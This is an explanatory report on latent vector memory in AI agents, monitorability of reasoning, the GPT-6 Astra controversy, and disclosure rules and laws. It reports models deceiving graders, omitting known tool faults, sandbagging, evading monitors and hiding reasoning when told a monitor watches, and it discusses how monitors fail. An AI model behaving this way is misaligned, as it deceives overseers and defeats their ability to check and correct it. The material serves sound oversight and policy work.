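Google DeepMind's researchers could test a decoding more rigorously by making the model run on the readable part alone. DiffusionGemma revises a block of text in rounds and passes vectors from each round to the next. Each vector is an average of word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each word, so the simplest decoding is a list of the most likely words.

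This test showed that eight words per position were enough. Keeping only words with a probability above 3% also preserved performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks. The researchers then examined the surviving words in replies to 800 user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% matched or resembled a word in the final reply no more than ten positions away, even in the earliest rounds. The eight-word version kept many unrelated words in later rounds. These were probably noise, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

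This is good evidence that a model can have latent steps and remain largely transparent. The study's monitorability tests are less conclusive. The replies ran over many blocks, and only text passes from one finished block to the next, so monitoring may work less well within a single block. The researchers also warn that the transparency may come from how Google trained this model, and that larger blocks or more reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to interpret. They did not deploy a monitor, and a monitor would be more expensive to run if it read the likely words from every round.

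Stored memory is a harder case than DiffusionGemma's vectors, which start out close to words and last only until the block is finished. A compressor can put information anywhere in Thursday's vectors, and the agent may use them for months. The Google result gives no reason to assume those vectors are readable, but the company could use the same method.

### A text record beside the latent memory

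The payroll company could avoid decoding by keeping a text copy alongside the vectors. But an archive of the source text doesn't show what information the vectors contain or what the agent concluded, so a rule might also require the agent to write down what it is storing.

Writing that account reduces the saving from latent memory, which was about $0.006 a step for the payroll agent compared with cached text. At Fable 5.2's output price, a 100-token note at each step would cost $0.004, and a 150-token note would use up the whole saving. A single 1,000-token note at the end of a session would cost $0.04, which is easier to justify, but it would leave more out.

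The text copy may also be wrong without anyone noticing. An agent with text memory has to work from its own notes, so a bad note tends to cause visible mistakes. An agent with latent memory works from the vectors and may never reread the text copy, in which case vague or false text doesn't hurt its performance.

Several experiments show how much written output can omit. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that Opus 4.6 had already correctly worked out as 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, though an auditor would want to know that the tool was faulty. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions forbade and labelled the script as having no macros. The autoencoder's explanations described an attempt to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

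Text can omit information a model used, even without deception. Researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs the model first filled in the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text lacked a digit that the calculation had needed.

### Testing a decoder

No single test can establish that a decoder is faithful, but the company could combine several before relying on one.

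*Plant facts and decode them.* The company could give the agent invented account numbers, prohibitions and failed attempts, let it store them as vectors, and count how many the decoder returns exactly. The facts should be unusual, because a decoder can guess that a person has no allergies. The company should also count statements that the decoder adds. If it returns all of 300 randomly chosen facts correctly, the true error rate *p* is probably below 1%:

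$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.01$$

This applies only to facts like the planted ones. It says little about plans or conclusions that the agent formed itself.

Another model could test the decoding by using it to predict what the agent will do when, say, someone requests a $4,000 payment. For comparison, it should also make predictions from the request alone and from the source text. If it is right 60% of the time with only the request, 65% with the decoding and 90% with the source text, the decoding conveys little of what determines the agent's choice, even if it reads well.

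The company could test the translation by replacing the vectors with it, which adapts Google's method and resembles restarting the agent from its text. The company would decode the vectors, have a different model paraphrase the result, encode the paraphrase as new vectors and delete the old ones. If the agent still performs as well, the paraphrased text contained the information it needed for those tasks. Paraphrasing guards against a private code in the wording, which is also why Redwood excludes text optimised to encode activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their explanations, or translating them into French, reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly.

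An agent that is hiding something might pass all of these tests, because it has no reason to hide the planted facts. The DiffusionGemma paper suggests training a model to reason strategically in its latent steps and keep that reasoning out of its answer. A company could similarly train an agent to hide a secret in its latent memory, then check whether the decoder reveals it. The company would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the compressor.

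### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

| Purpose | Memory built for decoding | Decoder for other vectors | Text record beside the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misbehaviour in progress | Good enough if the agent works from the decoded text | Good enough for choosing cases to investigate | Helpful, but a deceptive agent could leave things out |
| Reconstructing an incident | Good enough only with the source text archived | Provides leads that need other evidence | An archive shows what the agent saw; the agent's own account is weaker |
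| Correcting or deleting a memory | Promising but untested | Not good enough | Not good enough |
| Limiting long unseen planning | Good enough only if all stored state passes through text | Not good enough | Not good enough |

The clearest weakness of a separate record is that correcting it doesn't change the vectors the agent has already stored. If the memory is built for decoding, a developer could edit the decoded text and encode it again. Zhang and colleagues found that changing a name in one sentence mainly altered the vectors for that part of the passage, so it might even be possible to replace only those vectors. They did not test whether such an edit removes the old information completely.

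How much an agent can plan unseen depends on whether it continues from the decoded text or from the original vectors. Reading the vectors with an autoencoder or the J-lens doesn't shorten the opaque chain if the agent then loads the same vectors. NextMem's encoder feeds each vector back into the model to produce the next, so 15 vectors from a 36-layer model already form a chain of 540 layers. Decoding the vectors, paraphrasing the result and starting the next session from the paraphrase would stop the chain from growing, but the agent would then be using text memory.

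## Judging whether competition will push products toward opaque memory

A rule requiring readable memory is easy to follow while text is also the best commercial choice. If vectors become cheaper or more capable, developers that keep text will lose customers or profit. As of December 2026, the best-known agent products still appear to carry text from one session to the next. The closest precedent for a move away from text is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, though that change involved the model's reasoning, not its stored memory.

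### What products store now

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude keeps long-term memory in files, which it can create, read and edit in a directory that the developer controls. Anthropic's compaction service produces a written summary that the developer can also read. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a "saved memories" feature, which stores short notes that users can view and delete.

OpenAI's compaction endpoint for developers is a less clear case. It takes a long history and returns an encrypted item, which Bolin says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The phrase suggests vectors, but Kangwook Lee, a researcher outside OpenAI, inferred in March 2026 that the item appears to hold an ordinary text summary. If so, OpenAI can read the agent's compacted memory but the payroll company can't.

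OpenAI hid a related kind of text, the chain of thought, from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI wanted to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's output.

Encryption already protects text from competitors, so trade secrets are a weak reason to store vectors. But if OpenAI replaced the encrypted summary with vectors, the payroll company wouldn't notice, because it already can't read the summary, and OpenAI could no longer read the memory either.

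### The Astra reports

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth (also called a looped transformer), in which some layers run more than once for each token. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times puts each token through 100 layers of computation but stores the weights of only 60. This lets the model do more computation before it has to write any text.

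Neuralese, a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand, is commercially attractive. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of advanced models.

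Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The reported amount of recurrence seemed limited, but Greenblatt feared that OpenAI would increase it until the model did almost all its reasoning in vectors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

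Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and that confused reporting could set off a race into unmonitorable designs. Pachocki had warned about latent reasoning a year earlier, in a position paper written with Korbak and colleagues. As Hashim points out, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. The reply implied that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, and welcomed the clarification as great news.

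Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs that group and used to work at OpenAI, was less reassured. He wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and that Pachocki should help create an industry-wide standard. Several experts in Kahn's article shared this worry, and were less concerned about Astra itself than about rivals copying and extending the technique.

Stored vectors could lengthen opaque chains by much more than a factor of two. By Sheffield and colleagues' method, an agent that passes a final hidden state through 50 steps makes its longest opaque chain fifty times as long. If a doubling inside one model alarmed these researchers, they should be much more worried about a product that keeps building new memory vectors from old ones.

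### How much harder Astra is to monitor

The release documents confirmed that monitoring had become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about its form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
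| AISI's test of control over reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers caught from the reasoning, when the model had instructions to evade detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The minutes in the third row measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, which OpenAI had told both models to answer badly.

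In another test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its reasoning with a desk, a mug and dust floating in sunlight, and still gave the right answer. In March, OpenAI had reported that no model it tested followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. That figure was an average over traces of all lengths, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60.9%, but the change in six months is still large.

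In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, its reasoning was also less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but some of that gain came from Astra hiding stolen figures in more conspicuous places, rather than from greater honesty.

Simply mentioning a monitor also changed Astra's behaviour. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, added that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions. In those runs, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught every attack.

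Written reasoning remained useful for monitoring when the task required the model to write its reasoning out. OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly while it worked on software. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for unrelated maths always detected the attempt. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't yet hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A developer might reasonably accept weaker monitoring of a better-behaved model, but developers rely partly on monitoring to learn how well a model behaves. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming in evaluations.

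### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover the jump in what Astra can do without written reasoning, which extra loops would be expected to improve. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, went further and attributed the overall drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training on the reasoning itself.

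OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) gives a more mixed explanation. It studies two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Some architectural changes improve the first ability, and so does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before developers train it to reason or follow instructions).

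Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to reduce this number in every generation because better prediction usually makes a model more capable. They may therefore make models harder to monitor without ever deciding to.

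Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This partly reverses OpenAI's March finding that models with more reinforcement learning had less control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

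Pachocki's essay adds a cause closer to agent memory. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool calls. Developers have to train those messages and calls to be good, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning untouched by that training. Progress files are trained too, since developers want agents to write useful notes. OpenAI tries to protect the chain of thought from this kind of training, but as more of an agent's thinking moves into its notes and messages, less of it is protected.

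Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In terms of mutual information, the aim is to increase

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here *C* is the reasoning, *Y* is the output, and *H* measures uncertainty. The value is high when reading the reasoning removes most of the uncertainty about the output. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids directly rewarding reasoning that fools one.

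Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. These were test cases with known damage, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on Astra, but it is evidence that decline isn't inevitable. A developer could try a similar reward on the notes an agent leaves for its next session.

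### From reasoning to stored memory

Astra's loops run within a single pass and carry nothing over from one day to the next, so the episode is weak evidence about what memory products will store. But it is good evidence about how a developer behaves when a less readable design saves money. OpenAI had called monitoring written reasoning its primary bet for checking alignment. According to the reports, it still adopted a technique that lets a model do more without writing, though it kept the extra depth small.

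The public learned about the technique from an anonymous source. OpenAI has since promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it has new ways to show that alignment holds up in new situations.

The backlash also shows that some people in the industry support restraint. OpenAI researchers publicly opposed a race to less readable models, and several outsiders softened their criticism when they heard how small the change was. But outside criticism can't influence a company's decision to make a change if nobody outside knows about it.

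Customers handle stored memory directly, unlike the loops inside a model, which they never see. The payroll company's developer opens the progress file, corrects it and copies it to other tools, and would notice right away if it became a block of numbers. The developer would be much less likely to notice such a change inside an encrypted memory item, because its contents are already unreadable to them.

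### Commercial reasons to store vectors

For a single agent, using vectors saves about $0.006 a step compared with cached text, and almost nothing compared with a short summary. The saving grows when a job runs for months, when many agents share a GPU, or when the text is too long for a summary to preserve what matters. Businesses that run long tasks at a large scale therefore have the most to gain.

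Teams of agents have the added cost of reading each other's messages. Suppose 20 agents each write a 500-token update at every step, and each reads the other 19 updates. The team reads 20 × 19 × 500, or 190,000 tokens a step, which costs $1.52 at Claude Fable 5.2's price for uncached input. With 40 agents, the cost is $6.24 a step, because the number of messages to read grows roughly with the square of the team's size. If ten vectors could replace each update, and each vector cost the same as a token, reading them would cost the 20-agent team about $0.03 a step.

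Better organisation would remove most of that difference without vectors. One agent could read the other 19 updates and write a 500-token digest for everyone else. The team would then read only 19,000 tokens a step, which would cost $0.15. But the digest would leave things out, and the other agents would have to wait for it. Latent handoffs are most attractive where neither the omissions nor the delay is acceptable, such as when agents work closely together on one fast task.

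If vectors also preserved useful information that text loses, as Zhou and colleagues argue, a developer could sell a more capable agent as well as a cheaper one. So far, the evidence that vectors preserve this information is much weaker than the evidence that they are faster.

A provider may also like memory that works only with its own models. The payroll company can give its text notes to a rival provider's agent in an afternoon, but switching would be much harder if a year of experience existed only as vectors that the rival's model couldn't use. Encryption also makes switching harder, since only OpenAI can decrypt its compaction items.

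If models reveal less of their reasoning in words, developers lose less by switching to latent reasoning, so declining monitorability could itself become an argument for the switch. That argument applies mainly to catching misbehaviour as it happens. Even if notes no longer reveal a model's intentions, an auditor could still use them to see which files it read, and a developer could use them to correct a mistake.

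### Commercial reasons to keep text

A developer who saves money on serving by storing memory as vectors also has to find out why the agent failed. An engineer may have to rerun the job many times to learn what the memory contains. A company that sells agents to banks or hospitals would also have to persuade its customers' auditors to accept records that neither side can read.

Model upgrades are a significant obstacle to opaque memory. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on its price list by December. Vectors made for one version may not work with the next, so a provider with a million customers could have to rebuild a million sets of vectors at each upgrade.

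Training is also difficult. When a model learns from text, all the tokens already exist, so a GPU can process them in parallel. If each memory vector depends on the one before, the GPU has to compute them in order, and the training signal has to travel back through the whole chain. Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher who thought the reaction to Astra was excessive, cited training problems as a reason to doubt that Astra ran anything like 100 passes per token. This obstacle could disappear quickly if one company solved it and others copied the solution.

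The industry might also find it hard to reverse course. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that groups of agents might come to communicate in vectors because it is more efficient, and that switching them back to language would then be very expensive. That expense is a reason for caution now, but a company competing for next quarter's customers may give it little weight.

### A choice between two developers

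As an invented example, suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each earn $100 million a year from agents with text memory. Switching to vector memory would save a developer $10 million in serving costs and, if its rival still used text, win it $20 million of the rival's business. The switch would also cost it $15 million through slower debugging, failed upgrades and lost contracts with customers who need audits.

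A developer also spends $25 million on outside reviews and on reassuring customers if it is the only one using vectors. If both use them, customers come to see vectors as normal, and this cost disappears. The table gives annual profit in millions of dollars, with Alpha's first.

| | Beta keeps text | Beta uses vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha keeps text | 100, 100 | 80, 90 |
| Alpha uses vectors | 90, 80 | 95, 95 |

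Alpha does better when it uses the same kind of memory as Beta. If Beta keeps text, Alpha earns 100 with text and 90 with vectors, but if Beta uses vectors, Alpha earns 80 with text and 95 with vectors. The same is true for Beta, so each keeps text only if it expects the other to. Both earn more if both keep text than if both use vectors, but once both have switched to vectors, neither gains by going back alone.

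Let *s* be the saving in serving costs, *g* the business won from a text rival, *r* the value of readable memory to the developer and *p* the penalty for being alone with vectors. Text holds if both start with it and

$$r+p\ge s+g$$

Here that is 40 against 30. The outcome changes if the numbers do:

- If vectors made agents so much better that *g* rose to 40, Alpha would earn 110 by switching alone. Both developers would switch whatever the other did, and both would end up with 95 instead of 100.
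- If more customers demanded audits and *r* rose to 35, both would keep text whatever the other did. A developer alone with vectors would earn only 70.
- If readable memory lost most of its value and *r* fell below 5, the penalty would no longer be enough to stop the first switch.

Alpha may not know what Beta is doing. If it thinks Beta will keep text with probability *q*, it should also keep text when

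$$q>\frac{s+g-r}{p}=\frac{10+20-15}{25}=0.6$$

Suppose Alpha thinks there is an 80% chance that Beta will keep using text. Alpha expects to earn 96 with text and 91 with vectors, so it keeps text. Then a news report suggests that Beta has secretly switched, and Alpha lowers its estimate to 50%. It now expects to earn 90 with text and 92.5 with vectors, so it switches, even if the report is wrong. Pachocki worried about this kind of reaction to the Astra story.

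Secrecy also weakens the penalty. If outsiders have only a 40% chance of discovering that Alpha has switched, the expected penalty falls from $25 million to $10 million. Alpha then expects to earn $105 million by switching alone, which is enough to make it abandon text memory. In this example, the chance of discovery has to be at least 60% to deter Alpha from switching, so reliable disclosure could keep text memory in use even without a ban.

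The table leaves out harm to anyone except the developers. Alpha's profit doesn't include the harm to an employee who can't get personal details deleted, or to a company that a rogue agent attacks. Two developers could therefore both prefer vectors when society would be better off with text. A real market also has more than two companies, and a single competitor that doesn't care about the penalty could adopt vectors and lead the others to do the same.

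### Where vectors are likely to appear first

Providers will probably keep using text for memory carried between sessions, even if no rule requires it. Written summaries already capture most of the savings that opaque memory offers, the evidence that opaque memory performs better comes from small models, and readable notes are obviously useful to the people who buy agents. Providers would also have to rebuild every customer's opaque memory with each new model, which only a large gain in capability would justify.

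Handoffs between agents on a team are more exposed to competitive pressure. Using vectors for them saves more time, customers rarely read handoffs, and the vectors can be thrown away before the next upgrade. A developer might start by using vectors only for handoffs, then keep some because the next session could use them. Opaque memory could easily enter a product this way without anyone announcing it.

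*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a faster change. In March 2027, its fictional leading company adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model's written reasoning. The scenario illustrates how events might go, and the Astra reports confirm only that one frontier company took a small step in that direction.

Pachocki expects general AI progress to be limited increasingly by how far monitoring can be trusted. If that is right, readable memory will become more valuable to responsible developers, because they won't be able to deploy their best models without some way to check them. But less careful companies could get ahead by deploying anyway. Pachocki therefore wants shared safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

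### Signs of a shift

Outsiders can't inspect most companies' systems, but several changes would suggest that products were moving toward opaque memory.

- *Encrypted memory items get much larger.* Encryption hides what an item says but not roughly how long it is. Even fifty vectors can take up about a hundred times as much space as a 1,000-token summary. A small item wouldn't rule out vectors, because a developer could compress them, and a large one might just contain more text.

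- *Memories stop working after an upgrade.* Any capable model can read an old text summary. If a provider tells customers to rebuild their agents' memories for each new version, the memories may contain something other than text.

- *Providers start charging for memory vectors, or for passing caches between agents.* In December 2026 none of the four price lists compared earlier includes a charge for memory vectors. A public price would show that customers were using them outside research.

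- *Models do more without writing.* draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks all frontier developers to publish how this ability changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. A jump well above the usual trend could point to a new architecture or to contaminated test problems.

- *Outside evaluators see less text.* AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Missing summaries don't mean that the reasoning is latent, but they make a real change harder to notice.

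- *Companies stop publishing results they used to report.* OpenAI's system cards now include monitorability scores, and Pachocki has given a rough figure for depth. If a later model came without either, customers would have reason to ask what had changed.

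## Writing and enforcing a requirement

As of December 2026, the promises and laws that come closest to requiring readable memory mostly cover other records, such as a model's chain of thought or a log of its actions. A company could comply with nearly all of them while storing its agent's memory as vectors. Requiring readable memory therefore needs a new rule, which can borrow retention periods and ways of checking compliance from the existing ones.

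### Promises by developers

In April 2026, OpenAI promised in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) to report monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models. The promise holds for as long as monitoring the chain of thought "remains an important layer" of OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides whether it does. The company also aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought.

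Neither statement covers stored memory, so OpenAI could change its encrypted compaction item from text to vectors without breaking either one. OpenAI also does the checking itself. It has released most of its test data, but outsiders need a model's raw chain of thought to repeat the main tests, which OpenAI hides from customers.

The monitorability score has already changed once, which matters to anyone writing it into a rule. In tests that add a hint to the prompt, the researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They originally kept every problem where the hint seemed to have a positive effect, but chance alone produces such an effect in about half the problems where the hint does nothing. The monitor then had to detect an influence that didn't exist. On a test of deliberate underperformance, this made monitorability appear to fall late in a training run.

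Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a problem qualifies, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem qualifies if

$$\widehat{TE}_1>1.96\,\widehat{SE}_1$$

where the left side is the hint's measured effect in the first 18 runs and the last term is its standard error. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, OpenAI reports no score, and the late part of that training run fell below the limit. A law that set a minimum for the old score could have penalised a developer for noise. One that used the new score would need to make developers explain any that were missing.

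The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommends similar norms. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls for developers to publish monitorability evaluations, report the results in model cards "as appropriate" and, all else being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". These are recommendations, so a member that ignored them would break no promise. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, and researchers at Anthropic helped write the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, but a research paper doesn't commit the companies whose researchers wrote it to anything. Both companies have made a firmer commitment by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

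### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research published its disclosure proposal on September 10, 2026. The proposal addresses latent memory more directly than any of the promises or laws do, but it would not stop any company from using it.

Companies would report the highest opaque serial depth of any model in more than trivial use, and typical depths for the models that staff use most. Each company would also publish its method. Redwood includes unreleased prototypes partly because it's easier to abandon a design early than after a company has built products on it.

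Redwood says companies should "ideally" also disclose whether their agents communicate in latents, store shared memories in latents or receive parts of one another's KV caches. The word "shared" excludes the payroll agent's fifty vectors, which belong to one agent, so a company could use such vectors and still truthfully answer no to all three questions. It would be better to ask whether agents keep any latent state that outlasts a session.

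Outside evaluators would check the answers through interviews and whistleblowing, which would protect trade secrets because the evaluators wouldn't have to see the designs. For example, an evaluator could ask several engineers separately whether a session can load anything from an earlier session other than text. This method depends on asking the right people, since an engineer who trains the model may not know what the product team stores.

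For companies that don't want to report depth, Redwood suggests instead comparing what a model can do without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose a company's models have usually gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall. A new architecture that adds four points overall would then be expected to add two without written reasoning. If it adds six, four more than the trend predicts, outsiders should ask why. This measure would probably miss latent memory, because the model answers each test question without anything stored from earlier sessions.

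Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method made a model much deeper. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence it would need to approve them and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes to these architectures.

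The proposal is voluntary and covers only models near the frontier, so it would not ask a software firm to report adding trained memory vectors to a small open-weight model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control certain safety-critical products. These probably include an agent that helps decide whom to promote, but not one that fixes payroll software. The table uses the wording in the European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 13* and *Article 14*, and in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

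| Article | Main requirement | Could an agent with opaque memory comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Yes. A log of actions and results is enough, and the article sets no format |
| 13, transparency | Customers must be able to interpret the system's output, and need instructions for collecting and interpreting its logs | Probably. The duty concerns output and logs, not stored state |
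| 14, human oversight | People must be able to monitor the system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it | Probably, but this is the article most open to challenge |
| 19, keeping logs | The provider must keep logs under its control for at least six months | Yes, since memory vectors are not a log of events |

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to "duly monitor its operation". A regulator could argue that nobody can do this if the agent acts on a month of history stored as numbers. The provider could reply that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that a person can still read every action and press the stop button. The wording doesn't settle the matter, so a company that wants certainty about readable memory can't rely on it.

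The Act also doesn't specify what data to log, so providers have to work it out from their risk assessment and the system's purpose, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. A provider that identified unreadable memory as a risk would have reason to log what went into it, but one that overlooked the risk might log only tool calls. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. Ordinary logs are not enough for memory either, because a log of an agent's actions doesn't show which earlier files led to them.

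None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Providers will assess many of these systems themselves, and national authorities will be able to investigate.

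### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice is more relevant to human-readable memory and is already in use. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in another way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

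The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". A company normally sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time it goes on sale. The report describes the model's architecture and includes information that helps the office understand major changes in risk, such as whether safety measures still work "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the position paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing with the AI Office. But the public may see only a summary, and the code doesn't set a minimum level of legibility.

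The requirements for these reports don't mention stored memory, but several other provisions would help a regulator investigate it:

- Companies must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into their AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies must keep it for ten years after the model goes on sale.
- If a model's use in AI systems changes enough to undermine the company's safety case, the company must update its report. For a deliberate change to the model itself, it must do so before release.
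- Outside evaluators who monitor a model after release get access to its chains of thought, "if available". For testing before release, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that access can also include activations, which evaluators would need in order to study memory vectors.

After an incident, the code requires a company to analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led the model to act, and to keep its documentation for at least five years. If the payroll agent acted on fifty vectors and nobody had kept the text, the company might be unable to say what those inputs were. But a company that lacks some of the information need only record that in its report, so it could use an opaque memory and comply without identifying the inputs. The chapter may not apply at all to a firm that builds an agent around someone else's model, because it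 covers providers of models, not of AI systems.

### State laws and bills in the United States

California and New York enacted the first US laws on frontier models in 2025. According to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026), they regulate the largest and most powerful models, and bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah build on them. Like the code of practice, these laws focus on frontier developers and mainly require transparency about safety, not particular technical formats. So a developer could probably use opaque memory and still comply with both. Neither would help much with a small model whose memory someone else had built.

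Bills in Congress in 2026 would add several kinds of enforcement, but the published accounts of them don't mention opaque reasoning or memory. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the House's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require transparency and outside audits and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment by emergency order. *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Duplicate salaries at one company would fall far short of that. An auditor under the bill might still ask about latent memory if that memory made a frontier model harder to control.

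The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. A company can report only what it notices, so opaque memory might lead to fewer reports. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a September Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Questions about memory formats would fit well in that kind of law. Senate negotiators also want AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would override state AI laws, and it could do so without adding anything on memory.

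### Deleting a person's data

Data protection law may be a greater obstacle to opaque memory than AI law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often require a company to erase their personal data, whatever format it is in. The company then has to find every copy, including any its agent saved in its own memory.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a deleted secret survives in an agent's memory. They planted random codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in past conversations. The agent stored each conversation either word for word, as a list of key facts, or as a one-sentence summary. After deleting a code, the researchers tried to recover it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and sending fake debugging commands.

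Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that these attempts recover from a given tier *t* of the memory, such as the original records or the summaries. The main figure is the worst tier's score:

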